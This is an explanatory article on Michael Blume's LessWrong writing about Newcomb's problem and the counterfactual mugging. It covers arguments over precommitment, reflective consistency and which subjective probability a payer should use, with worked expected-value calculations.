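# Michael Blume (MBlume) on Newcomb's Problem and Decision Reasoning on LessWrong

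## Newcomb's problem and the LessWrong debate that Blume joined

Michael Blume, who posted as MBlume, was a physics graduate student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and an early contributor to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning that opened in early 2009. In its first months, the site's members argued at length about puzzles in which someone has predicted your choice before you make it and has set the payoffs accordingly. Blume's known writing on these puzzles consists of some comments from March 2009 and one short post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, from 20 July 2009. All of it concerns counterfactual mugging, a puzzle derived from Newcomb's problem.

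### Two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. Many LessWrong readers knew it from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), by the site's founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his version, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Omega put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and it has been right all 100 times so far. The opaque box is already full or empty when you choose.

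| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A two-boxer compares the rows within each column. Omega has left, and nothing you do now will move money into or out of the opaque box. If the box is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. If it is full, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Two-boxing gets you an extra $1,000 in each column, so you don't need to know which one you are in. Philosophers call this a dominance argument. The theory behind it is causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Yudkowsky reported that this was the prevailing view in the field.

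A one-boxer reasons from Omega's track record. Everyone who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it, and everyone who took both boxes left with $1,000. Your choice is therefore strong evidence of what Omega predicted, so if you take only the opaque box, you should expect to find the million. This reasoning generalizes to evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome.

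The evidential argument doesn't need a perfect predictor. Let q be the probability that Omega has predicted you correctly, whichever choice you make. The expected values are then:

- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000

At q = 0.99, the expected value is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The two options break even at q = 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to favour one-boxing. The threshold is this low because it equals one half plus half the ratio of the visible sum to the hidden sum, and the visible sum is comparatively tiny. If the transparent box held $500,000, an evidential reasoner would one-box only if Omega were right more than 75% of the time. A commenter under *Precommitting to paying Omega*, a March 2009 post by the LessWrong user topynate, made the same point with a figure of 50.1%, but added that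 you must have no way to fool the predictor. Someone who guesses your choice from what you have written about Newcomb's problem on blogs might be right 90% of the time, but you could still fool them by writing one thing and doing another.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this arithmetic but deny that it bears on the choice. The number q is the probability that the box is full given that you one-box. A causal theorist instead uses p, the probability that the box is full as things stand before you choose. Your choice has no effect on the contents, so p is the same for both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, even if Omega never errs. On this view, the one-boxer mistakes evidence that the box is full for a way of making it full. Philosophers often illustrate the mistake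 with an imaginary lesion that causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, where smoking itself does no harm. Quitting would then be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't reduce your risk of cancer.

### Yudkowsky on winning

One-boxers traditionally taunt two-boxers by asking, "why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers traditionally answer that Omega has chosen to reward people with irrational dispositions, and that it is too late to acquire one. In his post, Yudkowsky mostly attacks that answer. He started from the slogan "Rational agents should WIN", by which he meant that they should achieve whatever they value, which could include other people's happiness. He proposed to look first at which agents end up with the money and to work out from there what counts as reasonable. He thought two-boxers had instead settled on a method of reasoning first and then excused its results.

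Yudkowsky granted that a being could reward irrationality. It might pay only people born with a certain gene, or only people who list their options in English and pick the last one alphabetically, and a sensible person who missed out would have no reason to blame herself. Omega is different because it pays anyone it predicts will take one box, however that person reaches the decision. He also thought that a one-boxer doesn't have to believe the choice reaches back in time and fills the box.

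The best-developed reply he considered comes from the philosopher James Joyce, whose *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* he quoted. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Irene asks Rachel whether she wishes she were the type to refuse. Joyce argues that Rachel can admit she does and still be right to take the money. Given the kind of person Rachel is, the million was never in her account, and $1,000 was the most she could get. She envies Irene's options, because Irene could have had $1,001,000 by taking the extra $1,000.

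Yudkowsky answered with a principle that he treated as part of the definition of rationality: you should never envy someone else's mere choice. You may envy a person's genes or cheerful temperament, but Rachel differs from Irene only in what she decides, and she was free to decide as Irene did. To make the loss from two-boxing harder to dismiss, he changed what the boxes held. Suppose your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal, the transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He asked whether you would still want to be reasonable in the causal theorist's sense.

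The disagreement is about whether Rachel's choice is separate from her being the type who takes the money. If it is, Joyce is right, because her type has already affected what is in the boxes by the time she chooses, and her choice can only add or forgo $1,000. Yudkowsky's principle has force only if the two are the same thing, so that if she had chosen differently, she would also have been a person about whom Omega predicted something different. He asserted this more than he argued for it. Raising the stakes doesn't help him much, since a causal theorist who thinks the contents are already settled will want the extra serum even more.

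Counting the winnings is also a less neutral test than it looks. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, describes a case in *Poor one-boxers* in which two-boxers end up with more money. In an infinite row of copies of you, each copy first receives $1,000 if the neighbour on one side two-boxes, or $100 if that neighbour one-boxes, and then faces a small Newcomb problem. The copies care only about their own profit. If you are an evidential one-boxer, so are your neighbours, and you finish with $100 or $200. Two-boxers finish with $1,010 or $1,110. The case is a stronger objection to evidential decision theory than to Yudkowsky, who could say that an agent whose copies all decide alike should take both boxes there. But he would need a theory that recommends two-boxing in this case and one-boxing in the original problem.

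Yudkowsky knew that he owed his readers a rigorous decision theory. He repeated a common complaint that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to find, but that it is hard to develop a rigorous theory that yields one-boxing without absurd results elsewhere. He said that he had worked out such a theory, which he later called timeless decision theory, but wrote too slowly to publish it. He conceded that the post was not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory.

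### Binding oneself in advance

He and the causal theorists did agree about precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to an act that one might not want to perform when the time comes. If you can precommit to one-boxing before Omega examines you, a causal theorist will tell you to do it, because the commitment will then help cause Omega to fill the box. If you haven't precommitted by the time Omega has examined you, the same theorist will tell you to take both boxes.

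Yudkowsky considered that change of advice a defect. He worked on AI systems that can rewrite their own code, and he pointed out that a two-boxing system that foresaw a Newcomb problem would rewrite itself to one-box. The original system lacks reflective consistency, which means choosing, when the time comes, what one would earlier have wanted oneself to choose. Many economists and philosophers see nothing wrong with lacking it. People often have reason to commit themselves in advance, but when they have found no way to do so, they don't usually conclude that they must act as if they were committed. This dispute can stay fairly abstract in Newcomb's problem, because the reflectively consistent agent also gets the million.

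### The counterfactual mugging

On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, posted *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem in which the reflectively consistent agent loses money. Blume later called the response the biggest "hornet's nest" he had seen on the site. In the problem, Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and asks you for $100 because the coin landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega is perfectly honest, and your answer has no other consequences.

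Nesov set out the case for paying from the standpoint of someone who has not yet seen the coin. A person who would refuse on tails gets nothing on heads either, for an expected gain of $0. For a person who would pay, the expected gain is:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

So anyone who heard of the deal beforehand would want to be bound to it, and Nesov suggested signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refuse Omega its $100. As with the two boxes, the prediction can be quite poor. If Omega is right with probability q about both payers and refusers, a payer expects q × $5,000 − $50 and a refuser expects (1 − q) × $5,000, so paying is the better plan when q exceeds 0.505. An accuracy of 50.1%, which would be enough for Newcomb's boxes, is slightly too low here.

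But you learn of Omega's game only after the coin has landed tails, too late to agree to the deal in advance. Nesov added that you will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn you a reputation or help you in a later game. Many of his readers favoured the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe branches and every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch. They might have paid for the sake of their other selves in the heads branches. To rule out this reason, Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch, so almost none of your other selves receive the $10,000.

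A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed to a similar, earlier idea from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. The god's generosity depends on how the traveller would have treated a beggar. Because the encounters repeat, a traveller who gives to beggars will soon be better off. Nesov's version has only one encounter, and the coin toss has already gone against the person asked to pay.

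That takes away most of what made one-boxing attractive. A one-boxer expects to leave with a million dollars and does, whereas someone who pays Omega knowingly leaves $100 poorer. Commenting on their own post, topynate explained the difference in terms of temptation. In topynate's account, an agent who abandons the one-boxing plan at the last moment ends up with less money, but one who abandons the plan to pay, just this once and after seeing tails, ends up with more. Evidential decision theory doesn't support paying either, because once you know that the coin fell tails, paying is evidence that you will lose $100 and refusing is evidence that you will lose nothing. The LessWrong Wiki lists both causal and evidential decision theorists as refusing. It also distinguishes problems like Newcomb's, where following the earlier plan benefits you in your actual situation, from problems like the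 mugging, where it benefits some other person you might have been.

Yudkowsky's advice to watch who gets the money doesn't clearly settle the question either. Payers do better by an average of $4,950 among all the people Omega might visit, but refusers do better by $100 among those who have seen tails. Newcomb's problem has a similar split, since two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead of one-boxers if you compare only people whose opaque boxes had the same contents. But the one-boxer could decline to make that comparison because he didn't know what was in the box. In the mugging, Omega has in effect opened the box and shown you that it is empty. One commenter would have agreed to the bet when the odds were even, but now saw no point in honouring it: "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree."

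Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could be "an example of winning". Hardly anyone disputed that you should precommit if you get the chance, but people disagreed about what to do if you never got it. Blume answered that you should pay anyway, because you would want to be the sort of person who pays.

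## Blume's argument that you should act as the person you want to be

One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* saw no reason to give up money in a game that would never repeat. Blume's reply starts with the case where the coin lands heads. A moment from now, Omega apologizes and tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated asking you for $100 and you refused. You would certainly wish you had been the sort of person who pays. So right now, while heads and tails are equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person. Blume concludes that if you want to be the sort of person who does X given Y, then "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X."

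Blume probably wrote this, though archived copies of the thread omit the commenters' names. A follow-up in the same exchange begins "I'm saying" and restates the argument as a rule. In the discussion under *Precommitting to paying Omega*, the LessWrong user brianm quoted that rule and credited it to MBlume. Another line is more certainly Blume's, because topynate's post quotes it under his name. In it, Blume says that, for a rational agent, what you would do in situation X and what you would like to precommit to doing in X should be "one and the same question". The post appeared on 20 March 2009, the day after Nesov's, so Blume had written that line within about a day of it.

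Readers liked the line about X and Y. One said it captured "a lot of the motivation behind my choice of decision theory". Another recognized it as a core principle of virtue theory, the approach to ethics that starts from what sort of person to be.

### From wanting to doing

Applied to the mugging, the argument has five steps:

1. Before you know how the coin landed, you do better on average as someone who would pay on tails ($4,950) than as someone who would refuse ($0).
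2. So you should want to be someone who would pay on tails.
3. If you want to be someone who would pay on tails, you should pay when tails comes up.
4. The coin has landed tails.
5. So you should pay.

Omega's apology illustrates the first step, but regret alone can't support it. One commenter reversed the amounts, so that Omega would have given you $100 if you were someone who would hand over $10,000. On hearing this, you would still wish you had been that person, even though with a fair coin the disposition would cost you $4,950 on average. Another commenter replied that the odds matter. If Omega asks for the $10,000 one time in a billion and otherwise pays out $100, you should want to be someone who would pay. Paying and refusing have the same expected value when the chance that Omega asks is 1 in 101.

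The same reasoning supports one-boxing. You do better as someone who takes only the opaque box, so you should want to be such a person, and therefore you should leave the $1,000 when you face the boxes. Causal decision theorists already recommend precommitting to one box before the prediction is made. They can agree that you should want to be a one-boxer and deny only that you should therefore act as one when you face the boxes.

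The argument therefore depends on the third step, which can be understood in two ways. One commenter wondered how much of Blume's principle was true by definition and how much came from accidents of human psychology, such as our tendency to form habits. By definition, a person who doesn't do X when Y comes isn't the sort of person who does X given Y. This is hard to fault, and with a predictor as good as Omega, you can't have the disposition to pay and also keep the $100. But it follows only that refusing would reveal you as a refuser. After tails, you might happily accept that, because refusers lose out only on heads. Habit doesn't help much either, since Nesov stipulated that you will never meet Omega again.

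The other way to read the third step is that wanting the disposition gives you a reason to do what it requires. Blume needs this reading, but it raises the question of when you have to want the disposition. When the odds were even, you wanted to be someone who pays because of the $10,000. Once you know the coin landed tails, it isn't obvious that you still do.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka had described a similar gap in 1983. As Somers (2010) retells his puzzle in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, an eccentric billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money reaches your account hours before you are due to drink, and you needn't drink to keep it, so by the afternoon drinking gains you nothing. But if you can tell tonight that you won't drink, it is hard to see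 how you could sincerely intend to. Blume's principle implies that you should drink. A commenter on Nesov's post thought that the mugging was the same puzzle, but it is a harder case for Blume because the person who pays Omega loses $100 and gets nothing, whereas the person who drinks the toxin has already received $1 million.

### A rule in place of a precommitment

The sceptical reader wasn't persuaded, because the coin had already landed. In a follow-up, Blume conceded that it was a shame the problem gives you no chance to precommit, but argued that you could still decide now to follow a rule: take any action your past self would have precommitted to, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. The rule would give you any advantage you would have gained from a chance to precommit.

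Blume soon found a fault in this. A past self with perfect knowledge would have known that the coin was going to land tails, and so would have committed to refusing. Blume remained sure that paying was right but was "having a hard time figuring out what worlds the agent is summing over". He first tried to repair the rule by asking whether his past self could have learned some true fact that would have made him precommit. Learning that Omega's game existed would have made him commit to paying, but learning the result of the toss would have made him commit to refusing, so the repaired rule can recommend either act.

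The second repair was the line that topynate quoted, which treats deciding and precommitting as one question. It doesn't mention what the past self knew. A commenter objected that it compares two different situations. In one, Omega asks you for money after the coin lands tails. In the other, you hear about the deal before you know the result, and precommitting looks attractive only in that situation. Another commenter defended Blume's wording as a demand for consistency, meaning that if you won't pay in situation X, you shouldn't have been planning to pay in situation X either. That seems right, but someone who plans to refuse and then refuses is consistent too. To show that you should pay, Blume also needs the calculation at even odds and a reason to keep using those odds after the toss. He took up that difficulty in his July post.

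### Wanting to bind yourself and wanting to pay

In *Precommitting to paying Omega*, topynate accepted that precommitting was the best plan but denied that this meant you should pay. Replying to a comment under the post, topynate called Blume's line "just wrong", arguing that a rational agent can want to precommit to an act and still not perform it when the situation arises.

The argument uses the Bellman equation, a standard formula for planning over time, which values each situation by the rewards that can still follow from it. Before Omega appears, both results of the toss lie ahead. If you can arrange to pay with probability q, the arrangement is worth:

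q × $4,950 × (the probability that Omega appears)

This is highest when q is 1, so you should bind yourself completely if you can do it for nothing. After tails, the terms for heads drop out and refusing is better, even though the agent values money as much as before and did both calculations correctly.

To illustrate this, topynate imagined Omega appearing late one night, when no preparation was possible. In this scenario, topynate asks for proof of Omega's powers, gets it, confirms that the choice will have no other consequences, and keeps the $100.

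On this view, a real precommitment has to change something before Omega arrives. You could take away your own power to refuse, for instance by giving a trusted intermediary access to your bank account and orders to pay Omega. Or you could make refusing worse than paying, either through a deal like Nesov's third-party contract or by altering your brain so that paying feels good. Topynate ends the post with a light-hearted attempt at precommitment, pledging one beer to every member of LessWrong if topynate fails to hand over the money. Topynate doesn't list simply resolving to pay among these methods, and was curious how Yudkowsky could have precommitted without "brain hacking".

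In the comments, topynate said that someone who pays must either be unable to do otherwise, get more value from paying than from keeping the money, or be acting irrationally. Blume needs a fourth kind of payer, who could refuse and gains nothing by paying, but is still rational to pay. The two disagree mainly about whether such a person is possible.

Many decision theorists would side with topynate. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes it as standard lore in the field that in some situations it would be better to be irrational, and blackmail is one of his examples. A blackmailer has little to gain from threatening someone who is known to refuse whatever the consequences. Once you are threatened, though, paying may do less damage than refusing. You can thus have good reason to become a person who refuses blackmail without having good reason to refuse when threatened.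 *Newcomb University* lists a similar defence for causal decision theorists whose choices seem to punish them, which is that everyone can agree that people who expect to face many such situations would benefit from becoming a different sort of person.

The LessWrong user brianm defended Blume's rule, expecting to come out ahead on average by sticking to it, and compared the mugging to mutually assured destruction, the policy of answering a nuclear attack in kind. Retaliation kills millions of innocent people and saves nobody, but an enemy who is sure that you would retaliate has reason not to attack. Since the enemy may find a way to test you, the only sure way to avoid being caught bluffing is not to bluff. But brianm conceded that a future self who thought rationally about Omega's request would decide not to pay. The rule would have to work as a fixed response, or draw on something else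 the person valued, such as keeping their word. This argument supports the usefulness of Blume's rule but weakens his claim about what a rational agent does.

Other commenters considered a case with higher stakes. Suppose that on heads Omega would have explained how to build a safe superintelligence, and on tails it asks you to murder 15 people. One objection was that you would more probably be insane than talking to Omega. Yudkowsky answered that you should imagine a world where Omega is familiar and has long kept such promises. The commenter brianm thought that failing to go through with it would show the limits of human self-control, and that committing the murders would still be right if the prize justified them. The example convinced topynate that sticking to an earlier plan can't have unlimited value: "I don't care about my past selves nearly as much as I thought". But it is an awkward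 test of Blume's argument, because many people wouldn't want to become willing murderers even before the toss. They would reject the argument at its second step, before the question of acting on an earlier wish arises.

Nesov was unsure of the answer. He asked under topynate's post why a past self should get to dictate your actions, and whether you would also have to obey an ancestor from 50,000 generations back whose psychology was quite different. Blume's rule partially answers this, because it has you consult a past self who shares your current preferences, which excludes the ancestor's values. But you still defer to a past self who didn't know everything you know now, so Nesov's question about authority applies there too. Nesov was also drawn to Blume's side, and wrote that when you choose an act, you also determine what sort of person you are and how you make decisions.

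### The reply from reflective consistency

The main reply to topynate focuses on the method that produces an act rather than on the single act. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* who worked on AI decision systems applied Yudkowsky's point about two-boxing systems to the mugging, arguing that an agent who would refuse to pay will rewrite itself to pay. A method is unlikely to be right if its own user would replace it. The commenter wanted a theory that always does what it would have precommitted to doing, with no special cases, and credited Blume with the formula that treats the two questions as one.

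This argument is strong for someone designing an AI system, because writing the decision procedure binds the system before any coin has landed. It is weaker for a person who has never modified themselves and hears of the game only after the coin lands tails. topynate already agreed that an agent with the opportunity would change itself, and that the changed agent would pay. Showing that an unchanged agent should act as if it had changed takes a further argument. A second commenter doubted that people could even apply the formula reliably, since we respond differently to a situation when it is near. You can't trust your forecast of your own decision unless you can imagine the real circumstances in enough detail to react as you would in them.

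A later variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, gives a stronger argument for paying. Omega tosses a coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who ignores the result that didn't happen refuses either way and gets nothing, while someone who pays either way ends up with $9,900. Here topynate's style of reasoning does worse whatever the coin does, so the argument for paying no longer depends on an average over people who saw different results. That makes it hard to dismiss concern for the result that didn't happen as mere sentiment. The variant doesn't settle Nesov's case, where the payer who sees tails never collects.

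*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this way of thinking but claims less for it. It suggests supposing that LessWrong's writers were mistaken to think they were doing decision theory, and calling their subject "commitment theory" instead. Its first example is Omega threatening to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay $100. On this approach, Blume's advice is about what to commit yourself to now, and causal decision theory can cover what to do if you have made no commitment. The two sides could then stop arguing, but Blume would have to accept that these are separate questions.

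### A predictor who rewards refusers

A commenter called Caspian attacked the argument at an earlier point by inventing No-mega, a predictor as trustworthy as Omega. No-mega works out what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. It asks you nothing and offers you no choice. Yudkowsky replied that he would get the money if No-mega predicted what he would do knowing about No-mega, but not if it predicted what he would do without that knowledge, which was the case Caspian had specified.

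In a second version you do know. You have a box from which No-mega will emerge with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, and you can precommit before opening it. The expected values are:

- Paying Omega on tails: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refusing: p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy while p is below about 0.33. One commenter got 9/29, or about 0.31, by setting Omega's prize at 10 and the payment at 1, which makes the payment a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing has an expected value of $5,000, compared with $2,475 for paying.

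No-mega undermines confidence that you should want to be a payer, but not Blume's step from wanting to acting. No-mega rewards people for being refusers, whether or not they have precommitted. If No-mega is likely enough, you should want to be a refuser, and by Blume's principle you should then refuse. The commenters who defended paying pointed out that you could just as easily imagine a third predictor, the reverse of No-mega, who rewards payers. If this predictor is as likely as No-mega, the two cancel out, and which disposition you should want depends only on Omega's game.

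They also argued that the problem as stated includes Omega and doesn't mention No-mega. Once Omega is standing in front of you, its existence is practically certain, while No-mega remains a remote possibility. A critic objected that No-mega may have been just as likely as Omega if you set your policy by what you believed before Omega appeared, but if you set it by what you know now, you also know that the coin landed tails. Someone who pays therefore needs a reason to take account of Omega's arrival while disregarding its news about the coin.

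## Blume's question about which probability to use

In March, Blume could not work out which possible worlds a past self should average over when deciding whether to pay. He wrote a short piece about this problem, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*. In it he dates Nesov's puzzle to "a couple weeks ago", so he probably wrote it in early April 2009. He first shared it as a comment in *The Ideas You're Not Ready to Post*, a thread the LessWrong user JulianMorrison opened on 19 April for people who wanted help with unfinished drafts.

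On 20 July, Blume published the same text as a post with a new opening. The day before, Yudkowsky had listed some problems that his timeless decision theory couldn't solve, and Blume hoped this would be a good moment to get comments. An archive page on LessWrong shows 32 comments and a score of 4 points for the post, while other posts from 20 and 21 July scored as high as 125.

### Readers who would pay

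Blume wrote for people who would give Omega the $100, and warned that the post would "mean next to nothing" to anyone else. One reader objected that Blume was telling people who disagreed to stay away, when they only needed to understand why someone might pay. A second reader thought such complaints were themselves divisive. The first then suggested a milder notice, saying that such posts dealt with the subtleties of one-boxing and that anyone who didn't care about those could move on.

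Another commenter defended the restriction as a practical way to avoid repeating arguments that already had their own threads. This commenter was willing to accept a premise they disagreed with for the sake of a conversation, and thought the milder notice might make the purpose clearer.

The restriction also suits Blume's question. Someone who refuses after tails is already using a probability of 0 for heads, so they have nothing left to decide. If they had heard of the deal early enough to precommit, they could have used their best estimate at the time. Only someone who pays after learning the result has to choose among probabilities they no longer hold.

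### From a coin to an urn

Blume accepts the payer's calculation at even odds, but asks where the 0.5 probabilities come from. Omega called the coin fair, so someone just hearing about the problem is as likely to end up being asked for money as to end up where Omega may give some away.

He then replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble, and the money with utilons, units of value to the agent. A commenter spells out the new deal. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 utilons. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 utilons, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on blue. Omega has looked, and the marble is blue.

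You have spent a lot of time investigating the marble's colour, and your estimate has gone up and down over your life. Without your knowledge, a community of rationalists has also been collecting evidence about it, including your estimates, and running a prediction market, where people trade on the answer and the price serves as a probability. Omega now shows you a chart of the prices over the past few years. Blume ends by asking what information you should use to calculate the probability.

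Let p be the probability that the marble is red, and suppose that Omega predicts perfectly. A policy of paying on blue is then worth:

1000p − 1000(1 − p) = 1000(2p − 1)

A policy of refusing is worth 0, so you should pay if p is above 0.5 and refuse if it is below. Blume gave no figures for p, so the ones in the table are invented. The last column applies the same probabilities to Nesov's stakes, with red in place of heads.

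| Source of the probability | Probability of red | Value of paying, urn (utilons) | Value of paying, Nesov's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your original prior | 0.6 | +200 | +$5,960 |
| Your later estimate | 0.5 | 0 | +$4,950 |
| The market price | 0.3 | −400 | +$2,930 |
| Omega's report that the marble is blue | 0 | −1,000 | −$100 |

With Nesov's stakes, the choice of probability hardly matters. The prize is 100 times the payment, so paying is the better policy whenever the probability of heads is above 1 in 101. Only Omega's report lowers the probability below that. With equal stakes, the original prior favours paying, the later estimate is neutral and the market price favours refusing.

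One reader asked whether the change in stakes was significant. A commenter explained that Nesov had made the prize so large because money and value aren't the same thing. An even bet of $100 against $100 loses no money on average, but it can still be bad if losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 helps. Stating the stakes in utilons removes this complication, so an even bet is exactly neutral.

With equal stakes, Omega also has to be a much better predictor for paying to be the better policy. If Omega is right equally often about payers and refusers, its accuracy has to be above 50.5% in Nesov's game, but above 83% with the urn and a probability of 0.6 for red.

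The market makes the choice even harder. Its prices already reflect your estimates, so averaging the two would count your evidence twice. For an ordinary forecast, you would probably just use the latest price. But the marble is blue, and a good market would have moved towards blue as evidence came in. If the last price was 0.02, paying is worth −960 utilons, close to the −1,000 it is worth given Omega's report. Someone who uses the latest price but sets the report aside has to explain why they would act on nearly conclusive evidence but not on conclusive evidence.

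### Using what you believe now

Two commenters thought the answer was simple. One couldn't see what Omega added to the problem, since you were only guessing the colour of a marble and should do the best you could with all the information available. The other recommended using "the probability you believe it is now", which would already reflect your earlier estimates and the market's.

This is good advice for a bet on a marble that nobody has looked at. But once Omega has told you that the marble is blue, you give red a probability of 0, so the advice is to refuse, as it is in Nesov's original game. Refusing is a consistent position, and topynate reached the same conclusion in March, but it contradicts Blume's premise that you would pay.

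The commenters might have meant your estimate just before Omega named the colour. If you see the chart first, that estimate is 0.3 and you should refuse. If you hear the colour first, it is 0.5 and paying is neutral. Whether you ought to pay could then depend on the order in which Omega tells you things, which would be odd.

A third commenter explained why Omega matters. When you estimate the probability of an event, you normally use the facts that led you to ask about it. In the mugging, you have to estimate the probability of heads given only that someone tossed the coin, and ignore the fact that Omega is asking you for money. The commenter called this "an utterly alien question about probability estimation".

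The reader who had doubted Omega's role then wondered whether the marble differed from a coin about to be tossed, since it might have got into the urn by a deterministic process or been there for a long time. The reply was that a marble already in place is as random as a coin toss to anyone who doesn't know the outcome, and that the "tricky part" was deciding which partial information to count, though looking into the urn after Omega had revealed the colour clearly didn't count.

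A later variant on LessWrong replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, counting odd as heads and even as tails. A payer might give each a probability of 0.5, but only because they haven't calculated the digit. So they also have to decide whether to count information they could have worked out themselves.

### Cases with a natural cut-off

The commenter who defended Omega's role thought the same difficulty could arise without Omega, and mentioned hindsight bias in legal practice. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. A court deciding whether someone was careless may know that an accident happened, but it has to judge how likely the accident looked beforehand. It can at least start from the date the person acted and ask what they knew, or should have known, by then.

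A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* describes another case with a clear cut-off. A company prints 100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000, and sells them for $100 each. Buyers scratch the tickets one by one without finding the winner. When two are left, the company comes to your house, but you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one of them for you, but it loses, and he would like his $100 back.

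A ticket was worth $100 on average at the start, $5,000 by the time Bob bought his, and nothing after he scratched it. One commenter agreed to repay him because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. This seems the natural figure to use, because Bob took the risk at that moment and everything known by then was relevant to whether he was acting in your interest.

Other commenters doubted that the case closely matched Nesov's. You have a friendship with Bob to protect, and you may want him to do you similar favours in future. It also isn't clear that he would have handed over the winnings only if you would have repaid him for a losing ticket. The more important difference for Blume's question is that nobody buys anything in the urn case. The marble was in place all along, and you never agreed to a bet, so you can't use a purchase date to decide which estimate to use.

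### Planning from the prior

A commenter on the draft of *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* gave the most complete answer, but first disputed the premise that Blume's readers should pay. The commenter thought they shouldn't, because they weren't reflectively consistent and paying was no longer in their interest by the time Omega asked. In the commenter's view, someone "strong enough to be reflectively consistent" should use their prior, the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence, to compare complete plans that cover every way things might go, including what evidence might turn up. They should then choose the plan with the highest expected utility and carry out the part that applies to their situation. The evidence they have seen determines which part applies without changing which plan is best.

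With the invented figures, a prior of 0.6 and no further evidence to come, paying on blue is the better plan. It is worth 200 utilons, and learning that the marble is blue is no reason to abandon it. But Blume's agent could also see any of a range of price histories, and could plan to pay after some and refuse after others. So it can start from the prior without ignoring the market. How much the prices should affect the plan depends on exactly what Omega predicts, which Blume doesn't specify. Omega might predict what you would do on blue after seeing the same chart, or after seeing whatever chart a blue marble would have produced.

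This approach gives a reason for treating Omega's report differently from other evidence. The prize on red depends on what you would do on blue, so planning to refuse on blue also loses you the prize. The approach helps less with explaining where the prior comes from. The commenter admitted that it works best if the prior is "something inside you", and less well if you have to extract the prior from what you observe.

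The urn seems to be a case of the second kind. Few people would have a settled opinion about its contents before learning anything about it, and the 0.6 that looks like an original prior might be the result of a month's research. Starting from 0.6 gives you a reason to pay, but the same method can lead you to refuse if you start later, at 0.3. Blume's question remains partly open until you know how far back to go.

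### A test of two answers

A commenter on the July post thought it belonged under Yudkowsky's list of problems. The commenter believed Blume had "guess-and-checked" the two possible decisions in the coin case and kept the reflectively consistent one, rather than deriving his answer from a general decision theory.

The commenter said that a causal decision theorist might represent the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which acts lead from one state to another with certain probabilities and rewards. But in the mugging, the reward after heads depends on what you would do after tails, even though you never pass through tails on the way to it. The model therefore doesn't define a quantity that a reflectively consistent agent would maximize. The commenter wanted a general theory to include a formal way to represent such problems and a definition of what to maximize in each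 one.

This is a fair description of Blume's method, but the method fails in the urn case. With the coin, there is only one earlier probability to use, and it favours paying. With the urn, you would have wanted to pay when your estimate was 0.6, but to refuse if you had known the market price of 0.3. Either act can therefore pass the test, depending on which earlier state of knowledge you use. Blume didn't claim to have a general method, and he in effect asks for one in his closing question.

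### Whether impossible cases are worth discussing

Some readers were tired of Omega by this point. One replied to the draft by asking that the next article on the subject explain why anyone should care what was rational in such situations. In July, another reader called Blume's scenario the craziest yet and asked why anyone should consider something impossible. This reader compared it to code that runs only if a number is negative, even though the program has already declared that the number can't be. Such code takes time to write and uses storage, but does nothing. A commenter pointed out that some programming languages accept the declaration and then ignore it, so the check would be useful in those languages.

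The main defence was that strange cases quickly expose faults in a principle. You usually learn more by trying to break a principle than by testing it in daily life for a couple of weeks or on a few dozen likely situations. An extreme case draws attention to the principle's weak points and removes distractions. Another commenter added that Newcomb-like problems resemble everyday ones, such as keeping promises and responding to ultimatums. Omega's perfect honesty and the absence of any later meeting remove questions of trust and reputation, so you can examine what is left.

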